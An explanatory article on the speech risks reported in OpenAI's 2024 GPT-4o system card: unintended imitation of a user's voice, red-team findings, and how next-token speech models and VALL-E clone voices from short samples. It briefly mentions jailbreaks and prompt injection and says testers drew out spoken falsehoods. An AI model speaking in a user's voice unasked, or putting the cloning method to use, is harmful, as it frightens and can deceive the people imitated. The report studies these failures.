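# Unintended voice imitation and other speech failures reported in OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4o system card

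## GPT-4o's speech mode and the report on its failures

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 13 May 2024. It accepts text, sound, images and video and produces text, sound and images, and it was OpenAI's first model to do all of this in a single neural network. On 8 August 2024 OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card*, a developer's report on the model's risks, the tests run on it and the safeguards applied. It concentrates on speech. On rare occasions in testing, it reports, the model replied in a voice like the user's own without being asked to, an admission that drew attention at once. It also discusses whether the model would identify people from their voices, judge them by how they sound or speak harmful content aloud, and whether users might grow attached to it.

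By 2024, text chatbots were known to repeat falsehoods, and users could talk them into giving help that their developers had forbidden. Some of GPT-4o's speech failures look like spoken versions of these problems, while others seem impossible for a text model. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how GPT-4o works.

### What a transcript leaves out

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT held spoken conversations through a chain of three models. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), a simple model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and another simple model turned the reply into audio. The delay averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

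In this chain, GPT-4 writes the reply from a transcript alone. If a user says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice while somebody else whispers in the background, GPT-4 receives only those two words, without the tone, the second speaker or the background noise. It can tell speakers apart only by their choice of words. Its reply is also text, so it cannot carry laughter, singing or emotion. A chain of this kind also has no obvious way to copy the user's voice, because no recording of the user reaches the component that makes the sound.

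The narrowness helps with safety because there is text to inspect before anybody hears anything. OpenAI still recommends the design to developers who want that control. *Voice agents*, OpenAI's guide for people building spoken applications, suggests using a chain to store the transcript, run policy checks before the text model replies, and generate speech only once the system has reached an approved answer. A company can also use its existing text safeguards in such a chain without much change.

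GPT-4o's speech mode uses a speech-to-speech model, a single network that takes in audio and produces audio without needing a transcript in between. In Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024), Mark Chen of OpenAI said the company made the change because responses come faster and "the emotion doesn't get lost in this pipeline." Responses became much faster. OpenAI put the average response to audio at 320 milliseconds and the fastest at 232, which is about how quickly people answer each other.

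But the same processing that lets the model pick up emotion also lets it pick up a speaker's accent, probable age and distinctive voice. The model can also generate audio with any of these properties, and its architecture alone doesn't restrict it to one voice. OpenAI still transcribes these conversations and runs its moderation software on the transcripts, but the model no longer needs the transcripts to hold the conversation.

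### Sound as tokens, conversation as turns

Language models work by next-token prediction. A token is a numerical code for a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The system picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. OpenAI calls GPT-4o "autoregressive", meaning that it feeds each output back in as input.

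An audio token is the equivalent code for a short slice of sound. Once speech is a sequence of such codes, a model can predict the next slice as it predicts the next piece of a word. OpenAI does not explain in the card how GPT-4o encodes sound. The nearest public account concerns the Realtime API, a service that lets developers build on the same kind of model. OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* says that a GPT-4o model produces the service's audio and that OpenAI charges for both text and audio tokens. In its current documentation on voice costs, OpenAI counts one token for every 100 milliseconds of the user's speech and one for every 50 milliseconds of the assistant's. These are billing units from a guide that also covers later models, so applying the exact rates to ChatGPT in 2024 would be a guess, but the model should still have handled speech as a sequence of tokens for short slices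 of sound.

The same documentation describes a conversation as a series of turns. After each turn, the server adds the user's message and the model's response to the record, and it sends the entire conversation to the model again for the next response. For the second response, the input consists of the instructions, the user's first message, the model's first answer and the user's second message, along with a few special tokens that are not part of anyone's speech. The input for every response therefore includes a recording of the user's voice, in the same coded form as the model's own speech.

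Someone typing presses a key to send a message, but in ChatGPT's speech mode the software had to infer from silence that a speaker had finished. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that it could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn.

The system message is a block of instructions that the developer places before the user's first input. In GPT-4o's speech mode, it also contains a voice sample, which is a recording of the voice the model should use. OpenAI made these preset voices with voice actors. During post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to behave as an assistant, OpenAI gave the model example replies in the sample's voice. When GPT-4o starts a reply, its input therefore contains at least two voices, the actor's and the user's, and training has to make it continue in the actor's voice.

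### From demonstration to replacement

OpenAI demonstrated the speech mode in May 2024 but at first released only text and image input with text output. It promised the rest over the following weeks and months, with speech limited to preset voices. A public dispute soon followed over one of these voices, "Sky", which many listeners thought sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. The dispute was about OpenAI's choice of voice and did not involve a malfunction of the model.

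OpenAI postponed a small test release planned for late June. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT provides update on advanced Voice Mode* quotes the company as needing "one more month to reach our bar to launch." A small group of paying subscribers received the feature, called Advanced Voice Mode, on 30 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024). They could choose from four preset voices, and The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus* mentions systems to block output in any other voice. OpenAI published the system card nine days after that first release and gave more subscribers access in September.

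The card exists in two versions, which matters to anyone quoting figures from it. One is the web page. The other is a preprint of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that went up on the arXiv server in October 2024. Both carry the date 8 August 2024, so the date does not settle which wording is older. The account of the red teaming is nearly identical in the two, and so are the figures for voice imitation and speaker identification. Other things differ:

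- The web page has a footnote on the circumstances in which the model imitated users, and the preprint has no such footnote.
- The preprint gives lower scores for refusing harmful requests, in text and in speech alike.
- The preprint has an extra exception to the rule against identifying speakers: the model may answer if the content of the recording explicitly identifies the person.

Advanced Voice Mode was in use for a long time by industry standards. The programmer Simon Willison noted in 2026 that ChatGPT's voice feature had until then run on a GPT-4o-era model with a 2024 knowledge cutoff. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI made a new family, GPT-Live, the default. Paying users get GPT-Live-1 and everyone else gets GPT-Live-1 mini, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). The older mode remains available as a legacy option, partly because GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing.

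GPT-Live models are full-duplex, a telecommunications term meaning that they take in sound and produce it at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares full-duplex communication to a telephone, on which both parties can talk at once, and contrasts it with a walkie-talkie, on which they take turns. Advanced Voice Mode alternated between listening and speaking, like a walkie-talkie. A full-duplex model does not need to guess when a turn has ended, because many times a second it selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. The French laboratory Kyutai released an earlier full-duplex speech model, Moshi, in 2024.

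GPT-Live also hands difficult questions to a separate model. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers in September 2026, its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) described this second model as a text model running in the background. This brings back some of the old division of labour, although the part that converses still works directly on sound. OpenAI also still tests for the risks from 2024, and had red teamers try impersonation and speaker identification on GPT-Live.

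### The risks OpenAI named, and who looked for them

The 2024 system card has a table of speech risks and the measures against them. The first entry is unauthorized voice generation, OpenAI's term for any output in a voice it has not approved, whether or not a user asked for it. The table also lists speaker identification, which means naming a person from the sound of their voice. Ungrounded inference is a claim about the speaker that audio alone cannot support, such as one about intelligence or religion, while sensitive trait attribution is a claim about the speaker that audio could plausibly support, such as one about accent or nationality. The other entries are copyrighted content (including music), disallowed content in spoken form, and erotic or violent speech.

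The body of the card describes more risks. The model might work less well for people with some accents. OpenAI had only anecdotal evidence for another risk, that the model's refusals seemed weaker when the audio was poor or someone interrupted it. Testers got it to recite false information and conspiracy theories. It sometimes spoke foreign languages with a non-native accent. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance, meaning harmful dependence on a chatbot for company or support, in a separate section on societal effects.

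Much of this came from external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave before its public release. The work ran in four phases between early March and late June 2024 and involved more than 100 people. Together they spoke 45 languages, had backgrounds in 29 countries, and reported expertise in fields including law, child safety, and steganography.

| Phase | Testers | State of the model | Input and output | Conversations | Access |
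|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Single turn | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safety measures | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | Single and multiple turns | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safety measures | Audio, images and text in; audio, images and text out | Multiple turns | Internal tool |
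| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio and video in; audio out | Multiple turns in real time | Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app |

The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part more than once. The effort had grown since the spring, when OpenAI mentioned more than 70 outside experts.

Testers in the first phase could send one message to an unfinished model and receive one answer. Only the last group used the product roughly as a customer would, in live conversations on a phone, so one would expect most of the problems with interruptions, noise and cut-off sentences in that phase. OpenAI does not date the phases or say in which one the model imitated users, although the example it published came from a red teamer's session.

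OpenAI used the testers' findings to build numerical tests and to generate synthetic training data that addressed some of the problems. It also replayed some of the material in a variety of voices to see whether the safeguards held. Separately, it converted existing text tests into speech, which gave it far more test material than the red teamers could have produced by hand.

### Three questions for calling a failure new

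OpenAI's wording supports both the view that the risks of speech are new and the view that they are old. OpenAI refers to the "novel risks" of audio in both the launch announcement and the system card. But it also wrote in May that red teamers were looking for risks "introduced or amplified" by the new forms of input and output, and "amplified" implies that some of the risks already existed. OpenAI calls reciting falsehoods "a known issue for text in GPT models", though testers worried that a voice might make the falsehoods more persuasive. It describes the risks of deliberate voice cloning as "very similar" to those of Voice Engine, its earlier system for producing synthetic speech, so cloning is an old problem that comes from speech synthesis rather than chatbots. OpenAI concluded that speech did not meaningfully increase catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons.

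The card does not define "novel". Three questions, which are not OpenAI's, can be used instead of a definition: whether a text-only model could fail this way, whether the failure has the same cause as a known text failure, and whether existing text training and filters caught it.

The quickest way to check whether a failure is new to speech is to ask whether a text-only model could produce it, but this check is also the easiest to misuse. A text-only model has no voice, so it cannot copy anyone's, and voice imitation counts as new. The same reasoning would count a spoken insult as new merely because it was said aloud. The check is better at ruling out new failures. If a text-only model can produce the same conspiracy theory on request, the failure is not new, although speech has changed the delivery and perhaps the harm.

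The causes of these failures are harder to establish than the failures themselves, but knowing them is more useful to a developer. Two failures can look nothing alike and still come from the same weakness in how a model learns to continue a sequence. If a speech failure shares a cause with a text failure, experience with text should help developers predict when the speech failure will occur and what will reduce it. OpenAI has published little about GPT-4o's internals, so the evidence about causes is mostly indirect.

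OpenAI's existing moderation software checks the words in a transcript, so it can find an erotic or violent reply from GPT-4o. It can't detect that a polite and accurate reply was spoken in the user's own voice, because that requires examining the sound. OpenAI's tests had a similar gap, since they scored only the text of the model's spoken answers except when the test was about the audio itself.

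The three answers can differ. A failure might be impossible in text, have a cause familiar from text, and still get past every defence built for text. In such a case, cause and remedy should count most, because they determine which failures belong in the same class, and a developer who knows both can address the next one.

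## What testers heard when the model copied a voice

Nearly everything OpenAI published about the imitation incidents is in one sentence, one short recording with a caption, and one footnote. In the sentence, OpenAI reports "rare instances where the model would unintentionally generate an output emulating the user's voice" during testing. The recording and footnote appear only on the web page. The preprint and the PDF on OpenAI's site have just the sentence, so someone who reads only those documents learns that the model imitated users, but not what it sounded like or when it tended to happen.

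### The clip in order

OpenAI writes in the caption that the model "outbursts" the word "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. The recording has no transcript, so a fuller account has to come from people who listened to it.

The red teamer speaks at the beginning of the clip, according to heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature, now I'm terrified* reports that the model then answers in a male voice, shouts "No!" partway through, and continues in a copy of the user's voice.

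The most useful description comes from an argument on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *ChatGPT unexpectedly began speaking in a user's cloned voice during testing*. One participant couldn't hear any imitation and thought the "No!" was the model's usual male voice with some shouting added, nothing like the tester's. Another replied that the female voice after the "No!" was also the AI. The first participant then admitted having thought that voice was the tester "carrying on".

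The model seems to answer a woman in its ordinary male voice, shout "No!" in the same voice, and only then switch to a female voice like hers. If so, the shout and the imitation are separate oddities.

The forum listener's mistake is also the best public evidence that the model copied the voice well. The listener was sceptical of OpenAI's claim and still took the synthetic voice for the real woman's. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one person listening casually to a few seconds of audio. The mistake also suggests that the female voice wasn't giving an assistant's answer, since the listener would probably have noticed that the tester had no reason to give one.

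heise online presents "No!" as the model's response to the tester's sentence, whereas Laptop Mag places it partway through an answer. OpenAI's phrase "continuing the sentence" fits Laptop Mag's version somewhat better but doesn't confirm it.

### Coughs and road noise

OpenAI attached the footnote to its general statement about imitation, not to the clip. It says there that it has "correlated some instances of this behavior" with short, often inaudible voice messages from the user. It explains that users may produce these when they are somewhere noisy, for example using the model hands-free while driving, or when they need to cough. It adds that live speech requires more turns than typed chat, from both user and assistant, and that more of those turns are cut off or malformed.

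Because Advanced Voice Mode used sound to infer when a user had taken a turn, a cough or a burst of road noise could count as a complete message. The model would then have to reply to a turn with almost no speech in it. That might lead it to imitate the user's voice, for reasons that have to do with how it continues a sequence of sounds.

Some press reports made the connection firmer than OpenAI had. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* reported that a noisy input "triggered" the imitation. OpenAI claimed only a correlation, and only for some of the cases. To know how much a correlation like this means, one needs to know how common the short messages are in general:

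risk after a short message ÷ average risk = share of imitation cases that followed a short message ÷ share of all messages that are short

If half of the imitation cases followed a short, inaudible message, and only one message in twenty is of this kind, the risk after such a message would be ten times the average. But if all the cases came from people in moving cars, and half of all messages sent from moving cars are short and inaudible, the same finding would show no connection between such messages and imitation. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither share. Its staff could see the logs and presumably thought the pattern worth reporting, so it deserves some weight as a lead.

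The driving example involved hands-free use, which suggests that at least some cases came from people using something close to the finished product, either the last group of red teamers, who had the iPhone app, or OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI gives no reason for the imitation in the published clip, as heise online points out. It also doesn't say that the clip is one of the cases it had correlated with short messages. A participant in the forum thread guessed that a "weird noise on the input" had set off the imitation, which is possible.

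### Imitation, cloning and ordinary speech

Some of the confusion in the coverage probably comes from how OpenAI arranged the card. The card groups three quite different events under one heading, unauthorized voice generation, and calls the ability behind all of them "voice generation".

One kind of voice imitation is cloning on request. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads a recording of somebody and asks GPT-4o to produce a speech in that person's voice. The danger is fraud or false information, and the person at risk is usually outside the conversation. OpenAI says this could happen if it allowed such uploads, but doesn't report that a tester did it.

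Advanced Voice Mode also generates a synthetic human voice in normal use, whenever it answers in a preset voice. OpenAI gives this as its example of voice generation in a "non-adversarial" situation, meaning one in which nobody is trying to misuse the model.

The system card's next sentence describes the model imitating users without being asked. The only source for the copied voice is the conversation itself, and the person being imitated is the one listening. Fraud is therefore unlikely, at least in a private conversation. The user is more likely to be frightened or to feel that something has been taken from them.

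Futurism quoted the card's sentence about ordinary preset voices together with its sentence about imitation, and presented both as OpenAI's description of a single "terrifying instance". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI regarded copying users' voices as a normal use of the feature. Laptop Mag attributed the mimicry to Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech synthesiser that can copy a voice from a 15-second sample. The card doesn't support this. GPT-4o produces its own audio, and OpenAI mentions Voice Engine only as the tool it used to voice test questions and as a comparison when discussing the risks of deliberate voice cloning.

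### What "rare" leaves open

OpenAI describes the voice imitation as "rare" but gives no rate, so it could mean one conversation in a thousand or one in a million. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations might never come up among a hundred or so testers, but it would occur about ten times in every million conversations after release.

The system card gives no count of these instances either. The plural "instances" means there was more than one, and OpenAI could link only "some" of them to short messages, so there were probably at least a few.

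OpenAI also doesn't say which snapshots of the model did this. The cases would mostly show how an unfinished model behaves if they came only from early snapshots, but any in the final candidates would mean that OpenAI's training had not removed the problem. The card suggests that the problem remained, since OpenAI writes that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model". OpenAI relied on separate software to end the conversation when this happened.

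The GPT-4o system card doesn't explain how anyone judged that the voice resembled the user's. The caption uses "similar sounding" and the main text uses "emulating", and either could be based on a measurement or on a staff member's ear. The monitoring software wouldn't settle this by itself, because it was meant to detect when the output stopped matching the preset voice, and a voice can do that without resembling the user's at all. Anyone can hear a man's voice give way to a woman's in the clip, but it is harder to establish that the woman's voice is the user's. The public evidence for that is OpenAI's word and the reaction of a confused listener on a forum.

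### A bug, a horror story or a refusal

Reactions in August 2024 ranged from amusement to alarm. On the day the card came out, Willison (2024) called the clip his favourite of its "fun audio clips" and described the behaviour as a "(now fixed) bug". "Now fixed" was too generous, since OpenAI said the weakness remained. He seemed more upset that OpenAI had stopped the model from singing. Laptop Mag's Rael Hornby compared the feature to the T-1000, the shape-shifting robot in the *Terminator* films, and wrote of a chatbot putting on a "skin suit" of its user. The Decoder treated it as an "unexpected party trick". On the forum, one person thanked OpenAI for sharing the clip, and another imagined smashing all their electronics and moving to Alaska.

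Some coverage gave the clip less prominence. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users 'emotionally attached'* led with the possibility that people would form relationships with the model.

According to heise online, Ars Technica suggested that background noise might act on the model somewhat like a prompt injection, an attack in which text or sound hidden in the input takes control of an AI system. In both cases, something other than the user's intended words changes what the model does. But unlike background noise such as a cough, a prompt injection contains instructions that someone wrote for a purpose.

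The "No!" makes the clip so unsettling because it can sound as if the model is objecting to something or breaking free of its assigned voice. The description of a "firm" reply in heise online is close to the first interpretation, and Hornby's *Terminator* comparison is close to the second.

OpenAI describes no request that the model could have been refusing. Although red teamers are supposed to provoke bad behaviour, DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* says that the outburst was not a response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI also lists the incident among the non-adversarial cases. The footnote doesn't suggest a protest either. If the model had been objecting to its users, the incidents would probably have clustered around insults or unwelcome demands, but the only pattern OpenAI reports is with messages that had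 almost nothing in them.

The refusal reading also doesn't explain the stranger half of the clip, the copied voice, since GPT-4o could refuse in a preset voice and OpenAI trained it to do so. The model may instead have drifted into producing the tester's side of the conversation. That would explain the copied voice and might also explain the "No!", which people often say when an assistant has misunderstood them. But this is a conjecture about a few seconds of audio, and the "No!" itself seems to have been in the male voice, which counts against it.

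Two users later described similar experiences in the forum thread, though nobody appears to have verified either report. One had two ChatGPT sessions talk to each other and made a rule that each speaker should announce itself. He began his own turns with "Here is Frederik". After a few rounds, one of the sessions said "Here is Frederik again" and continued in what he says was exactly his voice, although he had selected a female one. The app then blocked the response. His rule may well have encouraged this, because it gave the model a set phrase for starting his next turn.

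The other user had asked about the Python programming language. The model finished its answer, kept talking, and then replied "yeah" to itself in a distorted version of the user's voice, ending with a little tune. In both stories the model supplied the user's next turn, without any defiance. In the first, the copied voice told the other chatbot that it had made a good point.

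## Why a speech model can slip into the user's voice

OpenAI reported when GPT-4o tended to copy users' voices but did not explain why. The most likely explanation, inferred from how models of this kind produce speech, is that GPT-4o answers by continuing the audio of the conversation. That audio includes the user's voice, so the model can continue in that voice.

### Continuing a recording of two people

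The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its slices:

p(reply) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the audio tokens of the reply, and c is everything in the model's input when the reply begins: the instructions, the voice sample and every earlier turn from the user and the model. The formula doesn't fix the voice of the reply. The model learned in training which voice is likely to come next, and c contains at least two candidates, the voice in the sample and the user's.

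*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes such tokens in a comparable system, Microsoft's speech synthesiser VALL-E. The system uses a codec, a program that compresses sound into codes and turns the codes back into sound. The codec divides each second into 75 frames and gives every frame eight codes. The earlier codes capture broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones add fine detail, so a model that chooses codes like these is also choosing a voice for every sound.

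Other codecs keep much less of the voice. Wang and colleagues also tested GSLM, an older speech generator whose codes discard the speaker's identity. Its output scored 0.126 for similarity to the original speaker on a scale from −1 to 1, while two real recordings of the same person scored 0.754. A model limited to such codes could hardly imitate its user by accident. Since GPT-4o did imitate a user, its tokens must preserve far more of the voice.

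The structure of the conversation normally keeps the two voices apart, but it could fail in two places. One is the end of the user's turn, where the software presumably inserts a marker to show that the assistant speaks next. The other is the end of the model's own turn, where the model has to produce a token that means "finished" so that the software stops generating. If the model doesn't produce that token, it continues predicting, and the user's next remark is what usually follows an assistant's answer.

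### A missing marker in numbers

Suppose a user coughs in a car and the software treats the cough as a complete turn. The model then has to produce its first slice of speech. To keep the example simple, assume that slice can only be in the preset voice or the user's.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before taking the end-of-turn marker into account, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the user's voice, because the last sound on the recording came from the user and people who cough in the middle of a conversation often carry on talking. In training, though, the assistant's voice nearly always followed an end-of-turn marker, so an intact marker multiplies the odds of the preset voice by 40,000. A marker in an odd place, such as after a cough, might multiply them by only 36.

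| End-of-turn marker | Odds, user's voice to preset voice | Probability of the user's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, after a normal sentence | 4 to 40,000 | 0.0001 |
| Present, but after a cough | 4 to 36 | 0.1 |
| Missing | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |

The middle row is probably closest to what could go wrong in the real product. Software that adds markers automatically would seldom leave one out. But OpenAI says in its footnote that turns in live speech are more often "truncated or malformed", and a model that learned what the marker means from well-formed conversations may give it less weight in malformed ones.

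One slice in the wrong voice lasts a fraction of a second, too short for anybody to notice. But the system adds that slice to the input for the next prediction. The recording now ends in the user's voice, which makes another slice in that voice more likely, so one unlucky draw can grow into a whole sentence. Because the draw is random, replaying the same conversation might well produce a normal answer. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they ran VALL-E twice on the same sentence and voice sample and got different pacing and emphasis.

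The same feedback helps keep ordinary replies in the preset voice. Once the model has spoken in that voice for a second or two, the most recent sound on the recording is the actor's voice, so that voice is the most likely to continue.

This protection must be strong. If each slice lasts 50 milliseconds, the unit OpenAI now uses to bill for the assistant's speech, a one-minute answer contains 1,200 slices. A constant risk of one in 10,000 per slice would cause a slip in about 11% of such answers (1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰), which is too often to call rare. The risk in the middle of a fluent answer must therefore be far smaller, and most slips probably happen where turns begin, end or break off. The published clip doesn't quite fit this pattern, because the voice seems to have changed partway through an answer. The change followed a sudden shout, which is a break in the recording, but whether the break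 mattered is a guess.

### Copying a voice from three seconds of speech

VALL-E does deliberately what GPT-4o seems to have done by accident. To clone a voice with it, someone supplies a three-second recording of a person, a transcript of that recording and a new text. The system places the recording's tokens at the beginning of the sequence, and the model carries on from there:

p(y | t, r) = p(y₁ | t, r) × p(y₂ | t, r, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | t, r, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

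In this formula, t is the text as a series of speech sounds, r is the recording and y is the new speech. The formula covers the first code in each frame, and a second network fills in the other seven. Apart from the text, the formula is the same as the one for GPT-4o's reply, with a recording of one person in place of a conversation between two.

Wang and colleagues trained the first network to predict the next code in 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, read by about 7,000 people. They did not train it separately to clone voices. The voice in an audiobook usually stays the same from one moment to the next, so the network learned to continue in the voice it heard. Wang and colleagues also put no marker between the sample and the new speech, and they note that this kind of training makes any opening part of a sequence a prompt for the rest.

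A model trained to continue the speech of many people will copy a voice by default when nothing marks a change of speaker. In the invented example, VALL-E always works in the bottom row.

On speakers it had never heard in training, VALL-E scored 0.580 for similarity to the real person, against 0.337 for YourTTS, the best earlier system in the comparison. Most of the resemblance came from the three-second audio sample. When Wang and colleagues removed the sample from the first network's input, the similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236, but the word error rate stayed at 5.9% because the text determined the words.

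Similarity increased with longer samples. For 108 speakers from another collection, it rose from 0.382 with three seconds of speech to 0.423 with five and 0.484 with ten. Somebody who has talked to ChatGPT for several minutes has supplied far more than ten seconds of speech, although the experiment doesn't show how far this trend continues.

VALL-E also reproduced the speaker's emotion and the room's echo. This would fit the forum report of a distorted copy of a user's voice, since a model that continues a flawed recording would tend to reproduce the flaws.

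The method spread quickly. *VALL-E 2* (2024) still had the model continue a sequence that began with the speaker's sample. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a popular approach to speech synthesis. OpenAI knew from Voice Engine, its own voice-cloning system, that 15 seconds of audio is enough for a convincing copy, but the system card doesn't explain how Voice Engine works or whether GPT-4o shares anything with it. The card's definition of voice generation includes "generating voices based on a short input clip."

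GPT-4o may need to imitate voices in normal use, since its system message contains a sample of the voice it should speak in. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable open, full-duplex model, which is given a text description of its role and a speech sample whose voice it clones. The paper reports that the model matches the intended speaker better than leading rival systems do. To follow a sample, such a model has to copy a voice from its input, and each user turn adds another voice to that same input. If GPT-4o works the same way, it imitates the user by applying a trained ability to the wrong recording, and OpenAI couldn't remove that ability without also losing the use of voice samples.

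OpenAI allowed only a few preset voices, so GPT-4o might instead have memorized them and used the sample only to identify which one to speak in. It would then have less need to copy a voice from its input. OpenAI doesn't say which explanation is correct.

OpenAI comes closest to describing a mechanism in its list of material for testing the software that monitors the voice. The list includes clips in which, according to OpenAI, "the model used a voice from the prompt as part of its completion." "Prompt" and "completion" are the usual terms for a language model's input and its continuation. The phrase doesn't explain why this happened in some conversations and not in others, but it is what one would expect OpenAI to write if the continuation account were right.

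### Chatbots that write both sides

Text models have long had a similar fault. A model that has only learned to continue documents treats a chat as a document with two speakers. If the transcript stops after the assistant's answer, a likely next line is "User:" followed by a plausible question. If nothing stops it, the model will write the question, answer it, and then write another.

Researchers sometimes want a model to write both sides of a conversation. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, needed conversations to train Kyutai's speech model, so they had a text model write dialogues between Moshi and a user named Blake. They asked for short turns and the small interjections that listeners make, and synthesised more than 20,000 hours of speech from such dialogues. The text model was told to write the user's lines, but a chatbot that overruns its turn uses the same ability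 when the application needs only the chatbot's side.

Users rarely see this problem because developers surround each turn with special tokens that ordinary typing can't produce, and post-train the model on conversations in which the assistant's answer ends with such a token. As a fallback, developers can give the software a stop sequence, a string such as "User:" that makes it halt and discard whatever follows. The problem tends to return when somebody runs a chat model with the wrong turn markers, because the model then produces an ending that the software doesn't recognise, or no ending at all.

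In the two forum stories about ChatGPT's speech mode, the model appears to have continued into the user's turn. The phrase "Here is Frederik" would have worked much like the label "User:" in a transcript. If so, the imitation has the same cause as a familiar failure in text models, where the model writes the user's next message. A speech model speaks that message instead, and it uses the user's voice because that voice has spoken all of the user's earlier messages.

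Turn markers and post-training work for audio as well as text, but a stop sequence can't detect the user's voice because the audio tokens differ for every user and with every word. The software has to evaluate the sound itself, which requires another model.

Markers are also harder to place in speech, where software has to infer the end of a turn. This is difficult even with a complete recording, and a live system has to decide once, without the audio that follows. To test full-duplex models turn by turn, *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) used a GPT model to find the turn boundaries in recorded conversations. The results varied between attempts, so the method combines several and merges turns that overlap by at least 30%.

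Speech also allows a failure with no close equivalent in text. A text model that writes the user's next message has changed roles, but a speech model could stay in the assistant's role and drift into the user's voice while giving a good answer. The nearest thing in text is a chatbot that picks up its user's slang, which few people would mind. OpenAI's caption for the clip mentions only that the model continued the sentence, so the clip could show either failure. If the model was still in the assistant's role, a better end-of-turn marker would not have prevented the change of voice.

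### Giving each speaker a separate stream

Some later designs do not need a boundary between turns. Moshi represents a conversation as two parallel streams of audio tokens, one for itself and one for the user, plus a stream of text for its own words. At each step, the model predicts the next tokens in every stream. In live use, the software replaces the prediction for the user with the user's real audio and never plays that prediction aloud. Défossez and colleagues contrast this with earlier speech models such as SpeechGPT, which put both speakers in a single stream and so need properly separated turns.

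A model that places the conversation in one sequence can also be rebuilt to use separate streams. *CharDuplex* (2026) did this with GLM-4-Voice, giving it one stream for the user's speech and another for the response. The response stream still has tokens that mark the beginning and end of a turn, and the model produces the end token when a user interrupts it.

Moshi could still imitate the other speaker even with separate streams, because its own stream can carry any voice. To test for this, Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. They used speaker-recognition software to compare each later segment of Moshi's speech with each speaker's opening segment. The voice was closer to Moshi's own opening in 10,249 segments (98.7%) and to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%).

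The true rate of imitation is probably lower than 1.3%. The test only measures which of two voices is closer, so it could mistake a laugh, a very short segment or a second speaker who happened to sound like Moshi for imitation. Running the software on real recordings of the actor who supplied Moshi's voice would show how often it makes the same mistake.

Moshi's voice didn't drift as the conversations went on. Its segments were closer to its own voice 98.4% of the time between 20 and 25 seconds in, and 99.3% of the time between 40 and 45 seconds. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) warns that models can have more trouble processing the conversation history as it grows, and that speech quality and responsiveness may suffer as well as memory. Moshi's figures cover too short a time to show whether the voice also becomes less stable in long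 conversations.

Défossez and colleagues attribute Moshi's steady voice to its training rather than to its separate streams. In the final stage, Moshi's stream always had the voice of one actor, who had recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, while the user's voice varied at random between examples. They conclude that using one voice for Moshi in this stage is enough to make the model keep to it. Moshi had both the separate streams and this training, so the result can't show how much each contributed. If they are right, a model with a single stream could keep to its own voice nearly as well, which is encouraging for OpenAI's approach of post-training on preset voices.

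Moshi's developers also prepared it for bad audio. During the last stage of training, they changed the volume of the user's stream in half of the examples, added noise in 30%, and sometimes inserted silences of up to 30 seconds. OpenAI linked similar conditions to some of its cases of voice imitation.

Even with separate streams, the model retains information about the user's voice. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) describes how two full-duplex models leak the speaker's identity through their hidden states, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a conversation. The paper is about privacy law, and a model can hold a voice in its hidden states without ever speaking in it, but the information is there and could be used for imitation.

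Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, uses a third arrangement. One component, the Thinker, writes the text of the answer. Another, the Talker, turns that text and the Thinker's hidden states into audio codes, one frame every 80 milliseconds. The user's voice can influence the Talker only through what the Thinker passes to it.

Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, fine-tuned the Talker on two new voices, using about 23 minutes of recordings for each. Chen encoded the recordings with Mimi, the codec built for Moshi. One widely used version of Mimi encodes the last frame of most recordings differently than the original version does. After training on codes from that version, the Talker ended 44% to 55% of its sentences in a burst of noise. Adding silence to the end of each recording before encoding cut this to about 1%.

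Although this fault is unrelated to the user's voice, it shows how readily a speech model picks up a flaw at the end of an utterance, where it also has to learn to stop. If badly cut turns were common in GPT-4o's training audio, they could have made the model less reliable at ending its own turns, but OpenAI hasn't said whether they were.

### Rival explanations

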